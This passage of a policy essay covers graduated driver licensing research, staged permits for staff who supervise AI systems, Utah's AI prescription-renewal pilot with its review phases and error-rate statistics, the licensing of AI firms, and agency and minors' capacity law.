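
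Foss and colleagues also concluded that graduated licensing had not made new 18-year-old drivers more dangerous. In both states, after the programmes began, people who started driving at 18 had overall crash rates similar to those of people who started at 16 or 17, and they improved faster. Californians who started at 18 did have the highest rate of injury crashes in their first year, but this was already true before the programme.

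If more people start driving at 18, there will still be more crashes at that age, even if each new driver is no more dangerous than before. The share of new drivers who got their licence at 18 did rise, from 11% to 15% in California and from 7% to 12% in North Carolina. Foss and colleagues could not tell whether graduated licensing caused this, and they note that most other recent research had found no notable increase in licensing at 18, or in crashes.

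The idea that the stages only postpone learning is harder to test. After three years, North Carolina drivers who had started at 16 under the new system were crashing 10% more often than their predecessors, once adjusted for changes among older beginners. By the same measure, people who had started at 19 were crashing 18% more often, though the programme never applied to them, so the increase among those who started at 16 may not be a delayed effect of the programme. Foss and colleagues suspected that the adjustment produced the pattern. The cause of the rise in crashes at age 18 is still unknown.

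Their results help to explain the fall in crashes at 16. The improvement was small among people who already had a licence. In North Carolina, the share of 16-year-olds who crashed in their first six months of driving alone fell from 14.1% to 12.3%, and part of that fall also occurred among older beginners. The researchers attribute most of the large reductions in other studies to 16-year-olds driving less, or only with an adult beside them. They also cite a study that attributes about half of the fall in fatal crashes at that age to better driving. Restrictions clearly protect teenagers while they are in force, but researchers disagree about how much better the teenagers drive afterwards.

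### New drivers in Ohio

Ohio used to require much more of new drivers under 18 than of older ones. Those under 18 had to complete 24 hours of theory, 8 hours with a professional instructor and 50 hours of supervised practice, and hold a learner's permit for at least six months. An 18-year-old could take the road test without any of this.

Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022), in *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, studied all 136,643 people under 25 who took the state's road test for the first time in 2018.

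| Age | Failed first road test | Crashes per 1,000 drivers, first 2 months | Crashes per 1,000 drivers, first 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 21.6% | 26.0 | 129.7 |
| 17 | 30.9% | 32.5 | 158.3 |
| 18 | 37.5% | 40.6 | 179.9 |
| 19–20 | 44.2% | 31.4 | 156.2 |
| 21–24 | 43.5% | 27.2 | 130.5 |

The simplest explanation for these figures is that age and training both matter. The 18-year-olds were still young and had missed the training. If only age mattered, the youngest drivers would have crashed most. Training alone can't explain why the crash rate fell steadily from 18 to 24, because almost nobody over 18 had completed it.

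Income explains part of the difference. Drivers from the poorest tenth of neighbourhoods had 176 crashes per 1,000 drivers in the first year, compared with 98 in the richest tenth, and poorer teenagers tend to get their licences later. After adjusting for neighbourhood income and education, test results and time with a permit, people who started at 16 still had 19% fewer crashes in the first year than those who started at 18. But the study had no data on how far anyone drove, and Ohio also restricted when the younger drivers could drive and whom they could carry, so some of the remaining gap may come from the restrictions rather than the training.

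In the same data, drivers crashed far more often once they could drive alone. Only 1.2% of the applicants had a crash on record before they got a licence, although they had held a permit for an average of 200 days. In the two months after they got their licence, there were about 3 crashes for every 100 drivers. Learners probably drive less, but even drivers with the full supervised training were at greatest risk soon after they started driving alone.

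A randomised trial in Pennsylvania should give better evidence about training. Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training*. The trial assigns about 1,000 learners aged 16 and 17 to six hours with an instructor, a two-hour online course in spotting hazards, or an online course that teaches no driving skills. A phone app will record how often they brake hard per 100 miles. The researchers expect to finish collecting the main results in December 2027. The only earlier randomised trial of professional driving lessons, published in 1983, suggested about 13% fewer crashes in the first six months and no lasting benefit.

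### A hundred supervised hours in Queensland

Queensland, in Australia, applies most of its graduated licensing rules to new drivers up to the age of 25. In July 2007 it doubled the minimum learner period to 12 months and began requiring 100 hours of supervised driving. Each of the first ten hours with a professional instructor counts as three, so a learner can meet the requirement with 80 hours of actual driving. Drivers then spend at least a year on a first provisional licence and usually two more years on a second. On the first, they can carry only one passenger under 21 late at night, apart from family.

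Injury crashes per new driver fell by 13.1% a year after the change, according to Senserrick, Boufous and colleagues (2018), in *Associations between graduated driver licensing and road trauma reductions*. This figure includes learners, who rarely crash, and the longer learner period probably increased their numbers. The researchers also compared provisional drivers with fully licensed drivers aged 25 to 29:

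| Yearly fall after the 2007 change | Provisional drivers | Full licence, aged 25–29 |
|---|---|---|
| All injury crashes | 9.3% | 6.7% |
| Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone | 3.6% | 2.4% |

Roads were becoming safer for both groups, and the new drivers improved only slightly faster. Their share of the state's most serious crashes did not fall any faster than before, although the reform was meant to reduce deaths and serious injuries. Queensland changed many rules at once, so we can't tell what the 100 hours contributed.

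### Extending the rules past 18

Governments have begun to close the gap at 18. Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, said that some young people "just wait" until training is no longer compulsory, because of cost or convenience. Hometown Stations (2025) also reported that 18- and 19-year-olds were involved in 58% of the fatal crashes that teenage drivers caused in the state. That share partly reflects the fact that more people hold a licence at those ages than at 16 or 17.

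Since 30 September 2025, Ohio has required training for new drivers aged 18 to 20 as well. About 25,000 more people completed it in the first year, an increase of nearly 30%, according to *Ohio Driver Training Expands Sharply One Year After New Licensing Rules* (2026). The state has not reported whether crashes fell. More than 81,000 people downloaded the state's app for logging practice hours in its first year. If researchers could link those logs to crash records, they could test whether supervised hours affect crash rates.

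Ohio may also lower its minimum age for a learner's permit. Its House of Representatives passed a bill to do so in November 2026 (The VW Independent, *Driver education bill passes Ohio House*, 2026). Writing for a road safety group, Austin objected in *OH: House Bill 463 Will Weaken Teen Driver Safety Law* (2026) that the bill would reduce the minimum driving age by six months. Masten's results support the objection, since a minimum learner age of 16 was associated with the largest net reduction in fatal crashes. An earlier start would be easier to defend if teenagers spent the extra months practising with an adult and could not drive alone any sooner than they can now.

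Northern Ireland separates age from inexperience more carefully. Under the scheme it introduced on 1 October 2026, car learners of any age must complete a logbook and wait at least six months before taking the test, according to the Department for Infrastructure's *Green light for Graduated Driver Licensing from October* (2026). Only new drivers under 24 face a limit on passengers between 11 pm and 6 am, which exists mainly because of how young people behave with their friends. The scheme is too new to have results.

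The case for including older beginners is reasonable, but American studies have found little or no effect of graduated licensing on people who start at 17, so the benefit at 18 or 20 may be small. Training, tests and the licence also cost money, roughly $400 to $550 in Ohio at the time of the 2022 study. In the survey by Tefft and colleagues, only 25% of young people from households with incomes under $20,000 had a licence before 18, compared with 79% from households with at least $100,000. Walshe and colleagues suggest subsidies for those who can't afford the training. Without subsidies, extending the rules to older beginners could keep poorer people from jobs they need a car to reach.

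### Does watching a machine count as experience?

Nobody appears to have tested staged permits for people who supervise automated systems, so applying these results to them is a matter of inference.

Learner drivers do the task while somebody else watches for mistakes, but people who supervise a machine are the ones watching. Regulators should therefore count their hours as experience of supervising that machine, not of doing the task. The FAA already does something similar when it refuses to count hours flown in helicopters with simplified controls towards a commercial licence.

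A trainee supervisor whose senior colleague catches every error they miss has never had to rely on their own judgement. If driving is a guide, the risk will be highest soon after that colleague leaves. A restricted stage would let trainees make decisions alone while limiting the harm their mistakes could do.

The comparison with driving is imperfect because drivers practise steering and braking on every trip, while supervisors of a reliable machine rarely have to intervene. The restricted stage of a supervisor's licence would therefore have to include simulated failures.

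### What a staged permit could look like

Suppose an AI system drafts repeat prescriptions at a clinic and nurses check them. The clinic could give nurses the authority to approve prescriptions in three stages:

| | Learner | Restricted | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the nurse may do | Recommend a decision, which a pharmacist confirms | Approve low-risk drugs alone while a pharmacist is on duty | Approve all repeat prescriptions the clinic allows nurses to handle |
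| Who checks the decisions | A pharmacist checks all of them before patients get the drugs | A pharmacist checks a random sample afterwards | A pharmacist checks a smaller sample |
| How the nurse moves on or keeps the permit | Finds planted errors in low-risk prescriptions | Finds planted errors in high-risk prescriptions | Repeats the test every year and after major software changes |

The clinic could require nurses to find at least 17 of 20 planted errors. A nurse who normally catches 90% of errors would have an 87% chance of passing, while one who catches 70% would have an 11% chance. If the AI made one error in 200 prescriptions, a nurse would have to check about 4,000 real prescriptions to see 20 errors. The test would also need many correct prescriptions and a limit on how many of them a nurse could wrongly reject, because otherwise a nurse could pass by rejecting everything.

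A good record in the restricted stage should not be enough for promotion. Sixteen-year-olds have fewer fatal crashes under graduated licensing partly because the rules keep them out of dangerous situations, and a nurse who approves only low-risk drugs will also have few serious accidents. A clinic has to test nurses on higher-risk drugs before letting them approve those alone.

Seniority should not exempt anyone either. A doctor with 20 years' experience may know far more about drugs than a new nurse but still be a beginner at noticing this system's mistakes. Even the most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment followed many wrong suggestions. The clinic could avoid making experienced staff wait by letting them take the tests on their first day and skip any stage whose test they pass.

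The maturity argument for graduated licensing applies less well to people who supervise machines at work, because most of them are adults. A minimum age of 25 for the job, for example, would need its own evidence. Inexperience is the better reason for staged privileges, and it applies just as much to a 50-year-old in their first week.

Staged permits would also take senior staff's time, which may be scarce. They are worth that time only where a supervisor's mistakes can do serious harm and practice makes those mistakes less likely. A health service could test whether the stages reduce mistakes by introducing them at randomly chosen clinics and comparing how many planted errors nurses at those clinics and at others miss in their first three months of working alone.

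## Licensing the AI system or the firm behind it

Under a staged permit, a regulator tests the nurse who checks an AI system's prescriptions. It could instead test the system and license it for a defined task, or license the company that runs it. Aviation authorities already do both, approving an aircraft's design and separately certifying the airline that flies it. Medical regulators have approved devices for decades, but the law has reserved decisions such as prescribing for licensed people. Utah was the first American state to let an AI system take over part of that work, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program*.

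### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah runs a "regulatory sandbox" in which its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend a state rule for one company if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. In October 2025, the office and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed an agreement with Doctronic, which offers a health chatbot and video visits with doctors. The service opened in January 2026.

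Utah let Doctronic's AI system renew prescriptions without giving it a licence. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite the word "Draft" in its title, the Division promised not to enforce the rules against unlicensed practice as long as Doctronic kept to the terms. The system may renew a clinician's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The original list of eligible drugs had 192 entries, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary by the Stanford health-law professor Michelle Mello.

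A renewal goes through these steps:

1. The patient proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the bottle or label.
2. The system looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national database of pharmacy records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a doctor.
3. It asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and tests, and whether the drug is working.
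4. It applies clinical guidelines, then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the patient to a doctor.
5. The pharmacist sees that an AI system produced the renewal and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

The agreement reduces doctors' review in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
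| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, and referred cases each quarter |

Hooper Lundy, a law firm, described the review requirement as covering the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, but the signed agreement counts 250 patients altogether. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since changed the rule. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. The drug list has at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular and metabolic drugs. If the groups match those classes, doctors will have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before all the groups can advance.

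### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a doctor, for example when the patient needed new laboratory tests. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. In the other 9% they wanted more information. They thought 69% of the referrals were appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

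Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out that Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing. In March, Mello criticised the lack of any plan for an independent evaluation, and the state has since started one.

A second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. In 97% of all recommended renewals, at least one of the two doctors found renewal appropriate. This method favours the system, because a second doctor might also have questioned some of the renewals that the first approved. A fairer test would have two doctors assess every case separately.

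The state told its medical board of an early finding that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other (State of Utah, *Healthcare AI*). That is encouraging, but the doctors and the AI could both be wrong. The doctors judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem it never asked about. They also reviewed a recommendation rather than deciding from scratch, so automation bias may have raised the agreement rate.

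The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists potentially important facts that a pharmacy database may lack, including recent laboratory results, a pregnancy, newly diagnosed kidney disease and a hospital's decision to stop the drug. A patient may not mention them either. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their medical records or have a free video visit, but decided against requiring either.

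Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one after seven months, with doctors approving every renewal. The agreement's 12-month term ended in October 2026, and the company needed the office's permission to continue after that.

### What 250 cases without a serious error can prove

About three months after the launch, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. When its system and doctors disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as anywhere from none to "minor-to-moderate". If the first 250 cases all pass without a serious error, how dangerous could the system still be?

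If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The highest plausible rate at 95% confidence is the one at which this chance falls to 5%. For 250 cases, that rate is about 1.2%. Dividing three by the number of cases gives approximately the same result.

| Cases reviewed without a serious error | Highest plausible rate of serious errors |
|---|---|
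| 28 | 10% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

At 100,000 renewals a year, a serious error rate of 1.2% would mean 1,200 errors. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases, more than the first two phases of the original agreement would provide together.

The table also shows why counting by medication group was an improvement. Under the original rule, 250 cases spread evenly over nine groups would have given about 28 in each, too few to rule out a 10% error rate for blood thinners. In practice, common drugs would have made up most of the 250, and the system might have moved to the next stage with very few cases involving rarer ones. With 250 cases in each group, the state can rule out an error rate above 1.2% for every group.

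The calculation assumes reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only 60%, ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 5,000 cases. The calculation also assumes the system stays the same. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after doctors had found some referrals too cautious. That may well help patients, but the earlier version would have referred the added renewals to a doctor, so its results are little evidence of how safe it is to approve them.

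This standard is stricter than the one for new doctors, since no medical board watches a doctor make 3,000 decisions before granting a licence. The reason for the difference is that a fault in shared software can affect everyone who uses it, as with Waymo's cars, while one doctor's bad habit affects only that doctor's patients. The evidence is also quicker to collect for software, because a popular system could handle 3,000 renewals in weeks and all of them would count as experience of the same system.

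Doctors' reviews accumulate more slowly in phase three. If doctors review 5% of renewals, the system must issue 60,000 before they have reviewed 3,000. A regulator could learn faster by having them review a larger share of renewals for risky drugs and by testing the system with invented patients whose answers should make it stop.

### The medical board's objections

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it started. They argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every refill, and that people who renew without this could stay on an unsuitable drug for months or years. Alan Smith, the board's chair, summed up what he felt the state had told the board: "And no, you don’t have a say in it." He was speaking for himself, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take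 over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press story.

The state refused the next day (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). It reasoned that doctors were still approving every renewal and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. The board, which has only an advisory role, has since set up a working group that discusses new proposals with the office before approval.

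Other groups share the board's concern. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer organisation, told the office that renewal often requires individual judgement and is not a low-risk administrative task. The American College of Physicians says AI should complement clinicians' judgement, not replace it. The American Medical Association's chief executive wants doctors to stay involved. Mello adds that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups, and easy online renewal removes that opportunity.

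The board largely compares the system with a refill in which a doctor reconsiders the treatment, while the office compares it with what its memorandum says often happens in practice, where a covering clinician works through a queue of requests with little individual review. Utah already lets pharmacists give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. A system that asks every patient about side effects could be better than a clinician who gives each request little review, even if it is worse than a careful doctor.

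But the office conceded that these comparisons are incomplete. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them. The pilot mainly covers long-term illness, where a patient's history matters most. The office argued that requiring access to records would add little safety, because the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. Its argument is weakened by the same memorandum, in which it asked for current laboratory results before patients could renew certain blood thinners on the list, and for a blood test with chlorthalidone, a listed drug for high blood pressure.

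The office also removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, used for headaches. The board's medical knowledge would have been useful before the launch, even if its members had an interest in keeping the work for clinicians.

Settling the dispute requires evidence about patients, but at three months the office had only anecdotal evidence of benefits. The state could randomly offer eligible patients either the AI service or an ordinary renewal, and compare missed doses, side effects and hospital admissions. Missed doses matter because a patient who can't get an appointment may stop taking the drug.

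### From a pilot to a licence

Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, regards the Utah pilot as effectively a medical licence. "We have crossed a threshold," he told the Associated Press. In 2025, Bressman and colleagues proposed licensing clinical AI. Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel made their own proposal in 2026, and the Cicero Institute, a think tank in Texas, has drafted a model bill. Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services.

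Bressman is not against AI prescribing, but he wants common standards for when a system is ready to practise, comparable in rigour to those for doctors. Utah's agreement already has a rough counterpart to most parts of a doctor's licence:

| | American doctor | Doctronic in Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Examination | National exams | No standard exam; clinicians reviewed the company's plan |
| Supervised period | Residency, usually three years or more | Doctors approve every renewal in phase one |
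| Scope | Most of medicine | Renewals of listed drugs |
| Renewal | Every few years, usually with further education | After 12 months, if the office agrees |
| Discipline | Board can suspend or revoke the licence after a hearing | Office can end the agreement at any time, for any reason |
| Liability | Patients can sue for malpractice | Patients can sue, and the company must insure or self-insure |

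The largest gap is the examination. Doctronic supported its application with its own study of 500 urgent-care video visits. Its system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. But the study is weak evidence about prescription renewals, because diagnosing a sore throat is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood thinner.

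An exam written for doctors would not fill this gap, because examiners assume that a medical student who passes also has abilities they did not test, such as noticing that a patient is confused. They can't assume this about a language model, which may also have seen similar questions in training. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford demonstrated the problem in an experiment with about 1,300 members of the public. When language models were given written medical scenarios directly, they identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models about those scenarios did so in fewer than 35%, partly because they left out details the model needed. Today's models may ask better questions, but a test still has to include patients using the model.

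The supervised period transfers better, and Utah has made it stricter for newer pilots. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reported that Nolla Health began offering first prescriptions for acne in September 2026, limited to creams and gels for adults. Doctors must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it is issued. For the next 500 patients, they review prescriptions daily after they are issued. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) describes this pilot and two other health pilots. To advance, a pilot of this kind must reach at least 95% agreement with doctors and miss no "hard stops", such as a pregnancy that rules out the drug. Doctronic's original proposal listed what the company would measure but gave no pass marks.

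Even a perfect record on hard stops may prove little if they are rare. If only ten of the first 100 patients have a condition that should stop the system, a system that catches all ten could still miss a quarter of such patients in the long run. Test cases with planted hard stops would be far more informative, and they put nobody at risk.

### Copies and updates

Medical licensing relies on the person who passed the exam being the one who treats the patient, but a company can replace an AI model overnight and keep its name. Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor substantially changes a tool after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic's agreement provides for regular updates and for using clinical outcomes in further training, so the system in phase three may differ considerably from the one that doctors supervised.

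A licence for an AI system should therefore apply to a particular version. Restarting the licensing process after every update would discourage companies from fixing faults, so the regulator could match the retesting to the change. A company that corrects the wording of one question might only need to rerun stored cases. If the company replaces the underlying model, doctors could again approve every renewal until the new version has passed the same test as the old one. Part 53 similarly requires nuclear plant owners to keep showing that their plant's design does not depend on its operators.

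Copying also makes a licence harder to suspend. If a million patients use copies of the same system, a suspension would stop the service for all of them, and some would run out of medicine. Before granting a licence, a regulator should ask who would handle patients' prescription renewals during a suspension. Otherwise the regulator may hesitate to suspend a dangerous system because so many people depend on it.

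An American licence for clinical AI would also involve both state and federal law, because states license doctors while the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, notes that a state sandbox can waive state requirements but not federal ones. Doctronic's executives consider their system part of medical practice, and they would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Under one long-term model that Utah is considering, the FDA would evaluate the system's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the Division of Professional Licensing would handle discipline. The Healthy Technology Act would similarly require both state and federal approval.

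### Licensing the firm

Unlike an AI system, a company can keep records, pay compensation and decide to report the system's faults. The company also still exists after it replaces the model. If a regulator licenses only the system, a company that loses approval for one version could submit a barely altered one the next day.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates two roles, which the same company may hold. The company behind the self-driving system must obtain authorisation and then answers for how the vehicle drives. A vehicle that travels with nobody responsible for driving it also needs a licensed operator, which oversees the journey and deals with problems such as breakdowns. Self-driving vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and a company must show that it has a good reputation, enough money and the ability to meet its duties. Giving regulators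 false safety information is a crime. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so there is no record yet of how well it works. The FAA's proposed Part 108 would similarly move responsibility from drone pilots to companies.

In England, the Solicitors Regulation Authority announced in May 2025 that it had approved Garfield.Law, a law firm built around AI. The firm helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Its system drafts letters and court documents, and the client must approve each step. The system may not propose case law, because language models sometimes invent cases. Named solicitors remain accountable for everything it produces, and the firm carries the same insurance that other law firms must have. One founder planned to check every document at first and only a sample later, much as Doctronic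 intends to.

The regulator could license Garfield without suspending any rules because it already licensed law firms as well as individual solicitors. Utah had no comparable licence to offer Doctronic, so it promised not to enforce the existing rules. A permanent firm licence would be clearer for patients and companies than a one-year promise.

Firm licensing has its own weaknesses. A company with excellent paperwork can still have a poor model, so the regulator needs to test the system as well. Expensive requirements may also protect large companies from smaller competitors, just as occupational licences can protect those already in a profession. Utah's office had about 40 more proposals waiting when it asked the medical board for help. It will need enough staff to examine them itself, because if it relies on the companies' own reports, it will depend on those who gain most from a good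 result.

### What discipline does that a lawsuit cannot

Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Patients kept the right to sue, but such terms could have discouraged them from doing so or weakened their case. The state's memorandum called for removing the malpractice clause and exempting renewals from the damages limit. The state's published rules now forbid companies in the sandbox from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm. They also require companies to have malpractice cover for AI, or to self-insure, before the first patient enrols. Self-insurance protects patients only if the company has enough money to pay claims, and a young company may not have it.

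Lawsuits are better at compensating people than at finding errors that do modest harm to many people. Suppose a system wrongly renews 100 prescriptions a year, and each mistake costs the patient $5,000 in treatment and lost wages. The total harm is $500,000, but few lawyers would take a $5,000 case that needs medical experts, and many of the patients would never learn that the renewal was a mistake. A regulator could find all 100 mistakes by auditing the records.

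Another problem with product liability, which makes companies pay for harm from defective products, is that American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. The European Union has settled this in a directive that covers software and is due to apply from 9 December 2026. Patients there will still usually have to prove that the system was defective and that the defect caused them damage.

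A medical board can suspend a doctor who is drunk at work before anyone gets hurt, and it can punish dishonesty that caused no financial loss. As with engineers, the threat of losing their licence also gives doctors a reason to refuse an employer's instructions, because insurance may pay the damages but can't restore the licence. In practice, boards are often slow and discipline few doctors.

Regulators can apply part of professional licensing to companies. Utah requires a company in its newer care pilots to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and doctors must then go back to approving every prescription, even if no patient has sued. It is harder to reproduce a professional's reason to refuse unsafe work. A company that loses its licence loses money, but an engineer who noticed the fault may have had no power to stop the release, and a manager who ignored it can find another job.

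Utah tries to keep a professional involved by putting a licensed doctor's name on every AI renewal. But in the signed agreement, the Division promised not to discipline doctors who rely on the system and whose only part in a renewal is to be its named prescriber. That promise is hard to reconcile with the office's public guidance, which describes the licensing standards for these professionals as "untouched". The waiver is fair to doctors who never see the renewals that carry their names, but it means that from phase two onwards, the prescriber named on the bottle may be someone who didn't make the decision and doesn't risk losing a licence over it.

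A better arrangement would name a doctor who has real control over the system. That doctor could approve each update, see every complaint and stop renewals without asking the company's executives. The medical board could then discipline the doctor for ignoring a known fault, but not for a single error they had no way of seeing. Bressman's proposed standards for AI would still matter, because even an excellent doctor could not make an unsafe system safe by supervising it.

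## The person who gives the instructions: minors' consent and the law of agency

A patient needs the capacity to consent to an operation but not the skill to perform it, and that would still be true if a machine performed it. Similarly, someone who can't draft a contract or read a balance sheet may instruct a lawyer or a broker. The legal requirements for the principal, the person giving the instructions, therefore stay much the same when AI takes over the professional's work. But this may remove the professional who used to check that the principal was fit to give instructions.

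### What the law asks of a principal

Agency law governs people who act for others. The main American rules are in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary by judges, lawyers and scholars that courts often follow. Under section 3.04, a person can act through an agent if, when the agent acts, the person has the legal capacity to do the same thing themselves. Legal capacity does not depend on skill, so an adult who knows no property law can sell a house through an agent.

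The rule for agents is much looser. Under section 3.05, almost any person can be an agent, and the agent's own capacity affects only the duties and liabilities the agent takes on. If a father sent his 15-year-old to buy a lawnmower, the contract would bind the father. North Dakota's code combines both rules in one sentence, which lets anyone with capacity to contract appoint an agent and lets any person be one.

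Agency law's main requirement applies to the principal, while licensing law places a separate requirement on the professional. A machine that performs surgery as well as a surgeon may weaken the case for requiring a surgeon's licence, but its skill doesn't affect whether the patient can consent.

Some acts cannot be delegated to an agent. USLegal lists voting, making a will and testifying in court. An AI system could not cast a citizen's vote even if it could predict that vote perfectly.

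### Contracts that a minor can cancel

The California Family Code's *Capacity To Contract* (2010) allows a minor to make most contracts in the same way as an adult. But the code's chapter on *Disaffirmance Of Contracts* (2010) allows the minor to cancel them before turning 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards. The California Supreme Court said that this power protects minors "from their own improvidence".

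A minor's right to cancel a contract doesn't depend on whether they understood it. Even a 17-year-old who read every clause of a gym contract can cancel it. The rule protects minors whether or not they have good judgement, but it also makes businesses wary of dealing with them. There is an exception for the minors who most need to make contracts. In an older case, the California Supreme Court noted that a minor without a parent or guardian able to provide for them could not cancel a contract to pay a reasonable price for necessities. Without that exception, a landlord would have little reason to rent a room to a 17-year-old living alone.

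California also forbids minors to "give a delegation of power", and *California Code, Family Code* (2025) shows that the ban was still in force in January 2025. A 17-year-old there may buy a laptop but may not appoint an adult friend to buy it for them. This is stricter than section 3.04, which would let minors do through an agent whatever they could do in person.

### When the agent is software

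Software that carries out tasks is not an agent in law, though engineers call it an "AI agent". Kleinberger (2011) writes that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. On this view, an AI assistant is a tool, like a telephone, and the person using it acts for themselves.

Suppose a 16-year-old in California tells an AI assistant to find and buy a bicycle for $600. If the assistant is only a tool, the ban on delegation by minors probably does not apply, and the teenager has made an ordinary contract that they can cancel. The answer could change if the company behind the assistant has agreed to act for the teenager, because a company can be an agent.

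A teenager who uses an AI assistant instead of a human agent also loses some protection. A human agent must be loyal to the principal, and may not take payment from the seller or work for the other side unless the agent discloses the important facts and the principal then agrees. An agent who took a 5% commission from the bicycle shop without the teenager's consent would break this duty. Software has no such duty, and the company that runs it may owe only what consumer law and its own terms require. Lawmakers could close this gap by making the company answer for its assistant as if the assistant were a human agent.

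Under section 3.04, the principal must also have capacity at the time the agent acts. Suppose a man with early dementia tells an AI broker to invest part of his savings every month, and a year later he can no longer understand the investments. A human broker's authority would end only once the broker knew that the man's loss of capacity was permanent or that a court had declared it. A written document can also preserve an agent's authority after the principal loses capacity. A human broker might notice the man's confusion on the telephone, but software that follows a standing instruction may never speak to him, so its designers would have to build in a regular check.

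### Gillick and the broken arm

Children gain capacity gradually, and courts have had to decide when a child has enough of it to consent to treatment. The leading English case is *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority and another* (1985). Government guidance said doctors could, in exceptional cases, prescribe contraception to a girl under 16 without her parents' consent. Victoria Gillick, who had five daughters under 16, asked the courts to declare the guidance unlawful. She won in the Court of Appeal but lost in the House of Lords.

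Lord Fraser thought it "verging on the absurd" to suggest that a 15-year-old could not consent to having a broken arm set. Lord Scarman held that a parent's right to decide on treatment ends when the child has enough understanding and intelligence "to understand fully what is proposed". Whether a particular child has reached that point is a question of fact.

Capacity also depends on the decision. Scarman wrote that a girl seeking contraception had to understand the medical advice and also be able to weigh moral and family questions, the emotional effects of pregnancy and the health risks of sex at her age. A girl might therefore be able to consent to a plaster cast but not to the pill.

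Fraser listed five conditions for prescribing contraception without telling the parents:

- The girl understands the doctor's advice.
- The doctor cannot persuade her to tell her parents or let him tell them.
- She is very likely to have sex with or without contraception.
- Her physical or mental health is likely to suffer without the advice or treatment.
- Her best interests require it.

Only the first condition concerns what she can understand. For the others, the doctor must judge her circumstances and welfare. Scarman admitted that his approach would cause uncertainty and leave much to doctors, but he trusted a trained profession that could severely punish abuse. This safeguard depends on a doctor, and an AI system that prescribed by itself would remove the doctor. Nolla Health's acne pilot in Utah avoids the problem by accepting only adults, so an age limit replaces an assessment.

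### A 17-year-old's bad back in Tennessee

American courts had begun to treat capacity as a question of fact even earlier. The National Youth Rights Association, an advocacy group, traces the idea of the mature minor to two Washington cases from 1967. A mature minor is a person under the age of majority whom the law treats as able to make a particular decision.

The Tennessee Supreme Court adopted the mature minor exception in *Cardwell v. Bechtol* (1987). Sandra Cardwell was 17 years and 7 months old and had a bad back. Two specialists suspected a herniated disc. In 1982, without telling her parents, she visited an osteopath who had treated her father. He decided the disc was not the problem, manipulated her neck, spine and legs for about 15 minutes, and accepted one of her father's signed cheques for $25. By that evening she could not walk unaided. Tests confirmed a herniated disc, and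 after surgery she still had not fully recovered when the case came to trial.

A minor's family argued that an osteopath had committed battery by treating her without a parent's consent. A jury found for him, an appeal court reversed the verdict, and the state's Supreme Court restored it. The Supreme Court noted that she had good grades, had driven since she was 16 and had used her father's blank cheques responsibly since she was 14.

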